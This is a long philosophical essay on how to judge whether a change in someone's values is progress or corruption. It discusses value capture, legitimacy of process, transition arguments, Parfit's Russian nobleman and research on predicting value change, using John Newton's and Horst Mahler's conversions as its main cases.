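People's values can also narrow when nobody has taken away any of their options. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple, John and Shelley, who wore fitness trackers on a long European holiday with friends. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship. He defines value capture as what happens when someone's values are subtle or still forming, her surroundings offer an explicit and usually simplified version of them, and this version comes to dominate her reasoning without her adapting it to her circumstances.

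His best-documented case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools before and after *US News and World Report* began to rank them. Students used to read about the schools' different missions, visit the schools and think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some were being practical, because employers also look at the rankings, but according to Espeland and Sauder a majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake. The ranking formula gives most weight to entrants' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment, and none to work such as serving poor communities nearby.

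Nguyen argues that this narrowing is hard to avoid, because large institutions need measures that strangers can apply the same way everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, each being enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could say how big it was. Distant officials found the acre much easier to use, but an acre of bog counts the same as an acre of wheat. Governments can be captured too. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life and publishes the ranking with a long report warning that it is a gross oversimplification. States became intensely concerned with their rank, although no reward depended on it.

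Unlike Christman, Nguyen does not base his diagnosis on whether the person consents. People buy fitness trackers because they want the numbers to motivate them, so they could learn exactly how the process works and still accept it. Nguyen thinks the harm comes from the poor fit between a standard measure and a particular life. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could, and he flourished. He could correct his aim because he was paying attention to how his life went under each one. A person can use a crude measure without being captured by it if she regularly asks whether it still serves what she cares about.

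Nguyen accepts that value capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks. Reducing carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, for example, require large numbers of people to pursue the same precise target. Moral rules are a more serious problem for using his account to detect corruption. Suppose a slave-ship captain had adopted, word for word, an abolitionist's rule that nobody may own another person, and had let it govern everything he did at sea. This fits the definition of value capture quite well, but the change is an improvement. We would not want him to tailor the rule to his personality and circumstances, since he would probably have exempted his own ship. Nguyen's argument is about which values help people to flourish, and it is less persuasive about values that protect other people.

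The account also does not cover people who take a bad idea and make it their own. Nguyen says that people who get the seed of a value from their family, culture or religion and then adapt it to themselves have not been captured. No institution gave Mahler a score to maximise, and he adapted the ideas he took up, combining Hegel, nationalism and his old hostility to the United States into an outlook that fit his own history fairly closely.

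### Being able to stop

Ammann explains the difference between Daniel and Elsa in terms of control. She calls a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, much as political philosophers judge a government's legitimacy by how it gained power rather than by whether its policies are wise. She suggests that what matters most is how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have gone home from any concert. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meeting, but the cult then set out to weaken her ability to leave.

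Legitimacy in this sense can come in degrees. Ammann's third character, Finley, comes to love jazz after a recommendation algorithm shows them one video after another about its joys. The company designed the algorithm mainly to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced Finley, and Ammann considers the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

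Children have little control over their upbringing, so it may fail the proposal's standard, and Ammann says she wants to examine parenting and education more closely for this reason. The standard also counts against some changes that adults might be glad to make. One reader compared these to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann acknowledged the point and gave her own example, a button that would magically turn everyone in the world against war. She would not press it unless it somehow left each person able to back out. She accepts that her standard will rule out some good changes because she thinks abandoning it would risk much worse ones.

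Her standard does not similarly rule out changes in which people go wrong slowly and of their own accord. Suppose Daniel had suspected there was something valuable in a racist movement instead of in jazz. He attends meetings for several weeks, finds them tedious at first, reads what the members recommend and gradually comes to share their outlook. He could have stopped at any time. By her standard, this change is legitimate if his coming to love jazz was.

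### Trusting the process and judging the result

A sound process can still lead to bad values, because it has to start from the values a person already has. A merchant who cares only about profit might reflect freely for years, check his facts, resist manipulation, and end up more consistently greedy. A poor process can also lead to good values. If a school beats a boy until he stops tormenting animals, he might grow up to care about them, and he would be right to care even if the school was wrong to beat him.

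Newton and Mahler are awkward examples for the view that the process behind a change shows whether it was progress or corruption. Newton gave up the slave trade because of an illness, and attacked it in print when a public campaign against it was already under way. Mahler, by his own account, read a difficult book alone and thought about it. Many people would trust Mahler's process more if they heard both described without the outcomes.

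Requiring a good history would also disqualify many desires that nobody objects to. *Autonomy and History*, an article on how desires become a person's own, considers the requirement that they have proper origins and Mikhail Valdman's alternative, that origins are irrelevant and the person must have deliberately decided the desire is worth keeping. It concludes that both requirements are too strict, because many autonomous desires meet neither. Love of one's home town is probably an example.

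A bad process does not show that the new value is bad, either. Suppose an observer thinks it 60% likely that a movement's values are an improvement. She meets a convert, then learns that a drug would have convinced him whether or not the values were better. His conviction is therefore not evidence either way, and her estimate stays at 60%. She has reason to lower it if using drugs is itself a bad sign, which it may well be, since people with good reasons can usually offer those instead. If movements with worse values were five times as likely to drug their recruits, her estimate would fall to about 23%. Nobody has measured that ratio, and schools that beat children have taught them good lessons as well as bad ones.

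It is also hard to show that the processes people approve of tend to produce better values. With factual beliefs, one can compare processes by counting errors. Drugs, threats and concealment lead people to false beliefs about as readily as to true ones, while open inquiry does better. Carlsmith considers applying to values the methods of reasoning that succeed in mathematics and science, where there are right answers, but asks why a subjectivist should expect those methods to have any authority over values. A realist can more reasonably hope that the methods carry over, but has no independent way to check the results.

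Defenders of the approach can reply that the process is often the only thing both the earlier and the later agent can inspect. Elsa will never agree with her pre-cult self about whether jazz deserves veneration, but both can find out what was in the drinks. The woman considering a religious community can't yet judge the life it offers, and its members can no longer judge it as outsiders, but they can all find out whether people who leave keep their savings, see their children and read the community's critics. She can do this before she joins, when it is most useful to her.

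This is a good reason to investigate the process first, though people who agree on the facts won't always agree about what those facts mean. Elsa may say that the drugs opened her ears. We can then ask whether she would let a rival cult, devoted to something she despises, use the same drugs on her sister. Most people object when their opponents use such methods, and they then have to explain why their own side may use them. A few would accept the methods from anyone, and discussing the process further won't resolve the disagreement with them.

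If a bad process produced the change, both the earlier and the later agent have some reason to discount the later agent's conviction and look for other evidence. If nothing was wrong with the process, they learn less from examining it. Reading Hegel is not suspicious, so anyone who wants to find out where Mahler went wrong has to look at what he took Hegel to prove.

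## Judging a change by whether it solves the earlier view's own problems

Mahler said he gave up Marxism because Marx had misunderstood Hegel. We need a standard for reasons to decide whether this was a good one, and the earlier and later Mahler might disagree about that standard too. Several philosophers have tried to avoid this difficulty by looking at the step from the old view to the new one. On their view, the step was an improvement if it removed a mistake that the earlier agent could have recognised, so nobody has to find a neutral standard first.

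### Arguments about the step from one view to another

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) argues that a Nazi and his critic usually share some moral principles, contrary to the common worry that the critic has nothing to argue from. Nazis didn't openly reject the ban on murder, but claimed that their victims were not really human, had committed terrible crimes or were a mortal danger to others. Taylor calls this special pleading, because it excuses an exception to a rule the speaker otherwise accepts, and he thinks such pleas barely survive calm examination.

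Where the common ground is harder to see, one can use a *transition argument*, an argument that a new view is better because moving to it from the old view removes an error or solves a problem. Sometimes the people who hold the old view already know about the problem. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon and looked in vain for something pushing it. Galileo and his successors decided that steady motion needs no explanation, which solved the problem and showed why the search had failed. Taylor points out that nobody could plausibly describe a return from Galileo to Aristotle as a gain in understanding.

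In other cases the old view meets its own standards, but its holders can't explain a rival's success. Before Galileo, scholars in the tradition of Plato and Aristotle wanted to know how each thing fitted into a meaningful order and how people should live within it. They expected practical tinkering to produce only scattered tricks. When the new physics gave people far more control over nature than such tricks could, its critics couldn't dismiss the result as irrelevant, because everyone already accepted that being able to get things done is one way of understanding the world.

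Taylor thinks some moral changes have the same structure. In the mid-eighteenth century, European courts could still have a criminal tortured to death in public. People at the time thought pain was bad, but they also believed that a terrible crime damaged an order running through both society and the cosmos, and that only a terrible punishment could repair it. Once people had good reason to stop believing in that order, they lost this justification for the torture, and their existing reluctance to cause pain could count for more. This account is persuasive, but the error it identifies is mostly a factual one about the cosmos. Someone who thought that criminals simply deserve to suffer could have stopped believing in the cosmic order and still supported the torture.

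Another kind of transition argument relies on how a person reached the later view, rather than on how well the two views perform. Suppose a man walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow spots. He rubs his eyes, looks again, and still sees it. He trusts the second look, however unlikely the elephant, because he knows that looking carefully improves his sight. Taylor applies the same reasoning to Pete, a boy who felt constantly cheated, screamed at his parents and was arrogant towards his younger siblings. Pete comes to see that he had been assuming, in a confused way, that the eldest child is owed more. He would never have defended that principle, and he gives it up once he recognises it. He is confident that he has grown morally because he changed his view by clearing up a confusion.

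Pete's confidence needs checking. People can confirm a second look by walking over and touching the elephant. But suppose Pete's parents really had given him most of the housework and excused the younger children. A social worker could then have talked him out of a justified complaint by telling him that he only wanted special treatment, and he might have felt the same relief. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know who did the housework and whether Pete had already believed that parents should treat their children alike. If he had been willing to defend the privileges of the eldest, he was not confused. He would have replaced one value with another, and this argument would not show that he had improved.

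Taylor says that even a successful transition argument shows only that the new view is "less false" than the old one. A third view might be better than both. He also accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures, and remarks that people today have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs.

### Explaining the old mistake

Taylor drew on Alasdair MacIntyre, whose essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* first appeared in 1977. It begins with people who discover that they have badly misread their own lives. MacIntyre calls such a discovery an epistemological crisis. One man believes his colleagues value him highly, and then his employer fires him. Another applies to join a club whose members he thinks are close friends, and they vote to keep him out.

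The man who lost his job needs more than a correct opinion of his colleagues. He has also lost confidence in his ability to judge people. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, explains that for MacIntyre such a crisis ends when the person can tell a new story about himself. The story must show why his old beliefs made sense to him and how they could have misled him so badly. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre extended this to whole traditions of thought and set three conditions for resolving a crisis:

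1. The new account solves the problems that caused the crisis.
2. It explains why the old account was open to that kind of failure.
3. It shows how the solution and the explanation fit into the tradition's longer history.

Sometimes people can meet the first condition only by borrowing from another tradition. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) argues that converting to that tradition can then be a move towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational choice.

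MacIntyre also warns against replacing one certainty with another. Jane Austen's Emma discovers that she has been wrong about the people around her and immediately adopts a new set of beliefs. Hamlet learns that his standards of judgement might fail him again. MacIntyre thinks Hamlet is right, because the most that anyone can claim is to have the best account so far. Mahler was as certain of his new beliefs as Emma was of hers, and told his audience that they would go to prison for the sake of the truth.

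The second condition is useful because it excludes converts who say they used to be wrong but don't explain why. But people can easily invent an explanation of an old mistake. The man who lost his job might decide that he was vain and mistook politeness for admiration, or that his colleagues had plotted against him for years and hidden it well. Both stories explain why he felt secure and why he was wrong. He can check the first by asking whether he had ignored complaints about his work. But if he treats every friendly word as part of the plot, nothing could count against the second. So MacIntyre's conditions should also require that the convert's explanation of his old mistake be open to refutation.

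### Whether liberals won an argument

Bernard Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, doubted that modern liberal values could pass a test of this kind. He called an account of how an outlook arose a "vindicatory" history if it gives both those who held the earlier outlook and those who hold the later one reason to recognise the change as an improvement.

Williams thought that the natural sciences typically have such a history. A later theory explains the observations that supported the earlier theory, and includes the earlier theory as a special case. For example, physicists before Einstein simply added speeds together. If a woman walks forward at speed *u* in a train moving at speed *v*, she passes the platform at *u* + *v*. On Einstein's theory her speed is

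(*u* + *v*) / (1 + *uv*/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. If she walks at 1 metre per second and the train moves at 50, the term *uv*/*c*² is about six parts in ten million billion, and nobody with a stopwatch could notice it. If both speeds were half the speed of light, the old rule would give *c* and the new one 0.8*c*. Someone who trusted the old rule can therefore see why it had always worked and where it fails.

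Liberal ideas of equal rights did not replace the hierarchy of the *ancien régime*, Europe's old order of kings and nobles, in this way. Williams argues that liberals could have won an argument only if defenders of the old order had agreed on some aim that liberal ideas served better. But ideas of freedom and reason were changing too, so the two sides probably shared no such aim until late, and liberals did not necessarily win by argument. The old order went through crises of confidence and legitimacy, whereas a science in trouble goes through a crisis of explanation. Liberals can still call the old order wrong, but they would only be saying that it fails by arguments designed to make such orders fail, and Williams wonders whether so weak a criticism is worth making.

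Queloz (2017), in *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?*, divides histories of ideas into three types. In a history of discovery, people came to use a concept because they were responding to the thing itself, as when physicists talk about electrons because their instruments detect them. In a history of progress, people on both sides of each change could have recognised it as rational, even if nobody discovered anything. Any other history is a history of change, and Queloz reads Williams as placing the history of liberalism in this third type.

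Anyone who claims a discovery needs a *theory of error*, an explanation of why earlier people missed it. Queloz notes that the ancient Greeks didn't know about electrons because they lacked the technology, and the same would be true of any society without it. It is much harder to say what kept them from discovering human rights.

Thomas Nagel had already defended a view that would answer Williams in *The Last Word* (1997). He held that to reason is to think in ways that anyone looking over the reasoner's shoulder ought to be able to recognise as correct. As Queloz recounts, Williams imagined Louis XIV looking over Nagel's shoulder while Nagel reasoned as a liberal. The king would not recognise the reasoning as correct, and Williams asked whether he ought to. Nagel can say yes, because an argument can be sound even if Louis rejects it. But he then has to explain why Louis, and most people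 who have ever lived, failed to see that the liberal argument was sound.

The king's case is easy to explain. Louis inherited the throne at the age of four, and his courtiers had every reason to tell him that God had put him there. It is harder to explain why so many peasants accepted the same order when they were worse off under it. The Church's teaching may explain this, but liberals also learned their values from somebody, and merchants who resented noble privileges stood to gain from equality. Interest and upbringing can explain almost any belief, so a theory of error needs something more. Huemer's suggestion that reformers were slightly less biased than their neighbours would help if we could measure bias without checking who favoured reform.

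In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan argues that Williams holds ethics to a stricter standard than science. Williams compares current scientific theories with their close ancestors, whose supporters would have reason to accept the change. But many people in the past held religious or supernatural outlooks that gave them no reason to see modern science as an improvement. Williams compares liberalism, however, with a distant rival. If he compared it with a closer one, he would find changes that both sides could accept, such as the change from a liberalism that supported empire to one that opposed it.

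Taylor could defend science by arguing that even people who reject it have to explain why its machines work. He also thinks that reformers won some moral arguments, including parts of the argument over the status of women. Once people could imagine treating women as men's equals, opponents seldom denied that this would be good in principle. Instead, they argued that women were less capable, or that the order of things gave them a different role. Reformers could test the first claim. In 1890 Philippa Fawcett scored higher than the top-ranked man in Cambridge's mathematics examination, which was evidence against it. But Cambridge did not give women full degrees until 1948, so defeating that argument was not enough to change the rule.

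Srinivasan's objection also makes it easier to judge whether a convert has improved on his earlier view, because we need to compare his new view only with the earlier one, not with every rival. Newton's condemnation of the slave trade need not persuade Louis XIV, as long as Newton would have had reason to accept it when he was a young captain.

Williams did not want liberals to lose confidence in their values. He thought history had formed both them and their outlook, and it was a mistake to wish for a point of view free of history. According to Queloz, Williams thought an outlook could still pass a more modest test, which is whether people can learn how they came to hold it and still respect it. Mahler's nationalism does badly on this test because it depended on a false account of the Nazi period. But a nationalist who admitted every crime and was still devoted to his nation above all else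 might pass.

### Growing into a value

Williams's challenge is about whether the earlier agent already had reason to accept the later view. The aspirants whom Agnes Callard describes in *Aspiration* (2018) have only part of such a reason, because they only half appreciate the value they are working towards. For example, a student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects that there is more in a symphony than she can hear. She may have to promise herself chocolate for listening to the end, which she would not need to do if she already loved the music. But she wants more than the chocolate, since she is also trying to learn. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, because they anticipate a value that she only partly grasps. Once she has come to love symphonies, she can explain what she was doing as a student better than she could at the time, because she now knows what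 she was trying to hear.

This gives some later agents a claim to authority even if they could not have won an argument with their earlier selves. But someone can grow into a bad value in much the same way. A young mate on a slave ship, for example, might be sick with pity on his first voyage and ashamed of it. He admires the old captain, who can order a flogging and then enjoy his dinner, and senses something valuable in this hardness that he can't yet describe. He imitates the captain, badly at first, and after three voyages he is just as hard. He now thinks his admiration was an early glimpse of what a man needs at sea, and his pity was childish.

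A defender of Callard's account could reply that he was not really an aspirant, because there was nothing of value for him to learn. But then we would have to know that a goal was good before calling anyone who pursued it an aspirant, so the aspirant's story could not be evidence that the goal was good.

We learn more by asking what happened to the things the mate used to notice. A medical student who feels faint at her first operation must also harden herself, but once she is a good surgeon she still takes the patient's pain into account and uses an anaesthetic. The mate got rid of his discomfort by learning to ignore the captives' pain, so his change looks more like a loss than a discovery. He will say that their pain never deserved his attention, but his own progress from admiration to hardness gives us no reason to believe him.

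### Newton's change, forwards and backwards

To apply these ideas to a convert, we can ask four questions:

1. Did the earlier view have a problem that the earlier agent could have recognised?
2. Does the later view solve it without ignoring something the earlier agent knew to be important?
3. Can the later agent explain the earlier mistake in a way that other people can check?
4. Could someone make an equally good case for the opposite change?

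Newton had no crisis of conscience about the slave trade while he worked in it, but his earlier view had a serious problem. As a devout captain, he accepted Christ's rule to treat others as he would wish to be treated. According to his pamphlet, he also felt bound in conscience to treat the captives as humanely as his own safety allowed, so he thought their welfare mattered. And he had lived almost as a slave himself in Guinea and knew how miserable it was. He could have seen that these beliefs were hard to reconcile with buying people. In 1688, a few Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had already used the same rule in a written protest against slavery.

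Newton later solved the problem by condemning the trade. He could do this without giving up his religion, but he had to stop believing that Providence had approved of his work.

He also partly explained why he had been wrong. No friend had ever suggested a scruple to him, and he wrote that the trade hardened the hearts of those who engaged in it. We can partly check the second explanation, since it implies that people who did not live by the trade should have been quicker to condemn it. The Germantown Quakers fit this prediction, but many people in Britain who had never seen a slave ship also accepted the trade, so hardening can't be the whole explanation.

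Defenders of slavery replied that Christ's rule required a master to treat his slaves as he would wish to be treated if he were a slave, which meant kindly, but did not require him to free them. Similarly, a judge would want to go free if he were the thief in the dock, but the rule does not oblige him to release the thief. But the thief, unlike the slave, has done something to lose his freedom. Some traders did claim that the captives were criminals or prisoners of war. This is special pleading of the kind Taylor describes, and it did little to justify a captain who, like Newton, had bought children.

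Now imagine the opposite change, in which an abolitionist clergyman becomes a slave trader and says he has corrected an error. He has a better case than one might expect. He believes the Bible is the word of God, and Leviticus allows the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring nations, so his earlier claim that buying people is always unjustifiable seems inconsistent with his faith. Raymund Harris published a scriptural defence of the slave trade in Liverpool in 1788, the same year as Newton's pamphlet. The clergyman could even explain how he came to make the error, by saying that the campaigners' descriptions of suffering had carried him away.

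But he could resolve the inconsistency without joining the trade. He could decide that the permission applied only to ancient Israel, or point out that Exodus makes it a capital crime to steal a man and sell him. If he does join, he has to disregard the captives' suffering, which he used to think important, or claim that reports of it were exaggerated, although former crew members had confirmed them. So although the opposite change can be described as correcting an error, it does worse than Newton's on the second and third questions.

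This comparison depends on what the earlier agent cared about. If a trader has never thought that Africans had any claim on him and has never accepted a rule that implies they do, Newton's argument reveals no inconsistency in his view. If he had felt sorry for the captives for a few years and then stopped, he could say he had overcome a weakness. A transition argument gives him no reason to leave the trade, but his consistency doesn't make the trade acceptable.

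### Mahler's version of the story

Mahler could have told a similar story about his own change. The West German far left of the early 1970s supported national liberation in Vietnam and elsewhere but distrusted national feeling among Germans. He could have called this inconsistent, because if other nations had a right to be free of American power, so did Germany. He could have added that the Red Army Faction had hoped to start a revolution and that the workers had not followed. He could have explained his delay in understanding this by saying that the victors of 1945 had taught his generation to despise its parents.

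Part of this is a good transition argument, because the Faction's theory of revolution failed by its own standards. But that was little reason for Mahler to become a nationalist. Suppose someone thinks that exactly one of three political programmes is right, and gives armed revolution a 50% chance, parliamentary socialism 40% and radical nationalism 10%. If armed revolution then fails in a way that has no bearing on the other two, he should give parliamentary socialism 80% and nationalism 20%. Some of Mahler's old comrades had also given up on revolution, and they went into parliament and then government.

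The inconsistency about national liberation might justify some sympathy for German national feeling, or a demand that American troops leave, but it can't justify honouring Himmler. Hegel's *Logic* can't justify that either. The book is about concepts such as being, quantity and essence, so even if Marx misread all of it, it would not follow that Germany needed a Fourth Reich.

Mahler's change also does badly on the second question. In 1968 he accused his parents' generation of standing by while the Nazis murdered millions. If he meant this, his 1968 self could have recognised the later view as an improvement only if it dealt with those murders in a way he could accept. He later denied the Holocaust, which is both false and a special plea. He also said that reason had been at work in the destruction of the Jews, and nothing he believed in 1968 would have given him grounds to agree.

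He would probably blame Allied propaganda for what he now sees as his earlier mistake, an explanation that resembles the theory that all one's colleagues are plotting. The Allies did try to change how Germans thought about the war. But the evidence for the murders includes German documents and the testimony of people who took part, and if he dismisses all of it as propaganda, nothing could prove him wrong. The opposite change is much easier to describe as a correction. A Holocaust denier might read the evidence from the trial of former Auschwitz staff in Frankfurt in the 1960s, find that he can't explain it away, and stop denying the murders.

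Newton therefore does much better than Mahler on these four questions, and we can show this without assuming that slavery and Nazism are wrong. But this result assumes that Mahler's 1968 accusation was sincere. If Fischer is right, Mahler had wanted all along to relieve the German nation of guilt. His later politics may then have served the same aim by different means, and his appeal to an inconsistency on the left looks more convincing. His denial of the Holocaust would still be false, but it would be harder to say that he had abandoned a moral concern.

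Newton's case also depends on how one describes his earlier self. A critic could say that Newton never took Christ's rule to cover Africans when he was a young captain, and that as an old clergyman, more than thirty years later, he credited his younger self with a principle he had not really held. If so, Newton came closer to replacing his values than to correcting a mistake. His letters and ship's journal from the 1750s are better evidence of his beliefs at the time than the pamphlet is, because he wrote them before he had any conversion to abolitionism to explain.

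## Whether the earlier agent is a better judge

An earlier agent, like a later one, judges the change by its own values. Those values are just as much in dispute and will nearly always count against replacing them, so distrusting converts is not enough reason to side with the people they used to be.

Suppose again that 60% of conversions are progress, and that 90% of people would condemn an improving conversion in advance, while 95% would condemn a corrupting one. Of 1,000 people about to convert, 540 would condemn a change that improves them and 380 would condemn a change that corrupts them. So 540 of the 920 who object, or 59%, are about to change for the better. On these invented figures, the earlier agent's disapproval is as uninformative as the later agent's approval.

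The earlier agent has some advantages. It knows the old values at first hand rather than from memory, and it judges them before a later influence, such as a drug or a skilled recruiter, has distorted its judgement. But every earlier agent is also the later agent of some previous change. When Newton took command of a slave ship in 1750, he had been devout for only about two years. If we distrust his judgement as an abolitionist because his values had changed, we should distrust his judgement as a captain for the same reason.

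In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit says that someone who expects to grow wiser should give more weight to her future values. If she can already predict a particular change and trusts it, however, she has in effect changed her mind. Someone who expects her judgement to decline should give more weight to what she used to value. As an example of decline, Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their selected poems. He thinks neither expectation is more likely to be right in general.

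A person might therefore give equal weight to the values of all her selves. Parfit thinks it is arbitrary to stop there. If she doubts her present judgement enough to give equal weight to the values she will hold at sixty, she should give the same weight to the values of anyone else who seems as likely to be right.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Parfit imagines a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as "only his corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her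 to revoke the document.

Normally, a person who has received a promise can release the one who made it. A friend who has promised a smoker never to give him cigarettes can ignore the smoker's pleas because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, but Parfit supposes that nothing clouds the nobleman's. The nobleman did tell his wife to ignore later requests, but that doesn't prevent him from releasing her. If a general orders an attack, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

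Parfit argues that the wife can still believe she is bound if she thinks of the two men as successive selves. In his view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, through memory, character and the like, which can be strong or weak. When the connection has weakened enough, she may feel that the young man she married is gone. She made her promise to him, so her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it, just as nobody could release her from a promise she had made to a friend, now dead, to help his children.

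Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses the same reasoning against the young man. If he and the middle-aged man are different selves, he is signing away somebody else's inheritance, and Parfit finds it plausible that people can commit only themselves. The wife will have changed too, and after twenty years she may be a new self who never made the promise. If both are still partly connected to their earlier selves, she keeps part of her obligation and he keeps part of his right to release her, and Beck sees no way to tell whether these cancel out. Beck adds that marriage vows end at death. If the young man has in effect died, she is his widow, and the document gives a widow no power to revoke it.

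Beck's point about the inheritance seems too strong. Anyone who gives money to charity leaves his later self with less, and nobody says he gave away another person's money. But the point about the wife is good, because a theory that frees her from her husband's wishes may also free her from her promise.

A simpler reason to let the gift go ahead is that the peasants need the land. This reason doesn't depend on which self has authority, and it might also support a change of plan. Suppose the older man has watched peasants in the next district receive land and lose it to moneylenders within five years. The young man wanted the peasants to be better off, so he would have accepted this as a reason to put the land in a trust instead. If the older man says only that he now prefers to live well, he has become the person the young man feared he would become. In Parfit's story, the wife has promised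 to refuse whatever the older man says, so her promise covers both cases. The young man would have done better to let her consent for reasons he would have accepted.

Now suppose the young nobleman despises the peasants. He signs an order that will evict every family when he inherits and, fearing that age will make him soft, asks his wife for the same promise. In middle age he pities the peasants and asks her to revoke the order. If he has changed as much as the socialist did, the argument about successive selves is as strong as before, yet few people would want her to refuse. It seems right that a promise to assist in cruelty never binds anyone, but she has to know that the evictions are cruel before she can tell whether her promise binds her. Loyalty to her husband's younger self is a reason to keep her word only if his ideals were at least tolerable, and her loyalty is no evidence that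 they were.

### How well people foresee changes in their values

The nobleman was unusual in expecting his values to change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and preferences. In *The End of History Illusion*, they argue that people of all ages think they have changed a lot but will change relatively little in future.

For the study of values, the researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a popular television show. The participants rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both described the same decade of life. For example, they compared eighteen-year-olds'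 predictions with twenty-eight-year-olds' memories. People predicted less change than the older group reported. The gap shrank with age but remained among the oldest participants.

The older group may have misremembered how much they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on such memories instead of data on actual change. This objection is serious because people's memories of their former selves can err in either direction.

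Quoidbach and colleagues partly checked whether people remember changes in their personality accurately, using a separate survey that tested 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. Their measure of agreement would equal 1 if nobody changed. It was 0.52 between the survey's two tests, 0.51 between their own participants' present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between present and predicted ones. So people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. But the researchers had no such comparison for values.

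The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected instead to how the study measured predicted change. Suppose a woman's concern for success is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over ten years. Her best forecast is that it will stay where it is, so the researchers would record that she predicted no change. When it then moved by a point, she would seem to have underestimated the change even though she made no mistake. In one follow-up, the researchers asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in what ways, and found the same gap. This partly answers Ellenberg, though the question wasn't specifically about values.

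Later research on life satisfaction gives the illusion less support. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used a survey of 2,390 American adults who rated their lives from 0 to 10, predicted their rating ten years ahead, and rated their lives again about nine years later. On average, younger and middle-aged people were too optimistic, and older people were too pessimistic. 38% accurately predicted how much their rating would change, while 36% expected too little change and 26% expected too much.

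Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that averages hide individual changes. If one person's score rises and another's falls by the same amount, the average stays the same. Harris and Busseri (2020) accepted that the size of changes is informative, but said that their direction matters too. Direction does matter to someone deciding whether to take precautions against a change. But life satisfaction is not a value, and predictions about it may go wrong in different ways from predictions about values.

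In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, the Cardiff University psychologist Colin Foad and two colleagues studied which way people think their values move (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2021). They asked 934 people in four studies to rate the importance of their values in the past, present and future. In the first study, 124 students used a scale from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In all four studies, people thought that their values changed over time. The values they expected to hold helped predict what they intended to do in future, even after the researchers controlled for their present values.

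Earlier research found that people who care more about wealth and power tend to care less about equality and helping others, and that when one concern grows, the other tends to shrink. Younger participants' ratings of their values over time did not reflect this conflict, though older participants in the fourth study may have recognised it. A young man could therefore expect to become more ambitious without realising that he might also become less generous. But Foad and colleagues recorded only how people saw their own values, so their results don't show whose forecasts were accurate.

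People who are bad at predicting their future values may still be good at judging their present ones. A woman may be wrong to think that she will still oppose the death penalty at sixty and yet be right to oppose it. However, people who expect to change very little are unlikely to prepare for a change, whether they should resist it or welcome it.

### Why the present should be the best point

Other people do expect their values to change and think that any change would be for the worse. In "The Reversal Test" (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to examine this sort of attitude, mainly toward proposals to enhance human abilities. If someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent, we can ask whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is about the best, and she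 should give a reason. Otherwise we may suspect that she prefers it because she is used to it.

Suppose a man gives a tenth of his income to help strangers. He thinks caring less about them would be corrupt and caring more would be fanatical. His grandfather gave a fiftieth and thought the same of his own concern for strangers, and his granddaughter may give a fifth and think the same of hers. Unless their circumstances call for different amounts, at most one of them can be right.

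The man might have a good answer. Perhaps several generations tried different amounts and found that a tenth worked best, or perhaps the change itself would be costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord accept that such reasons can justify keeping things as they are.

But he is more likely to answer that any other values would be worse by his own standards. That would be true of nearly anyone, whatever their values, so it gives no reason to think that his are the best. If he means that they are best by an independent standard, he has to explain how he came to hold the values it favours. The same applies to a later agent who thinks that moral progress happened to end with her values.

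Bostrom and Ord's second test, for people who say they worry about the burdens and risks of change, can be adapted to values. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less honest, and a training programme would exactly cancel its effect. Most people would accept the programme. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become more honest than they originally were unless someone undoes the training. Anyone who would leave the training in place probably didn't think the original level of honesty was best.

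Neither test supports any particular change in values. A person can accept that her values are probably imperfect and still have good reason to resist the next recruiter she meets, because most of the ways her values could change would not improve them.

### Dividing authority between the selves

If neither the earlier nor the later agent is a reliable judge, perhaps both should have a say. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends this idea in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate article about decisions that are likely to change a person's values, such as whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the present self decides for all of them. The present self should give some weight to future selves because they will live with the result, and it may owe something to past selves that made sacrifices for it.

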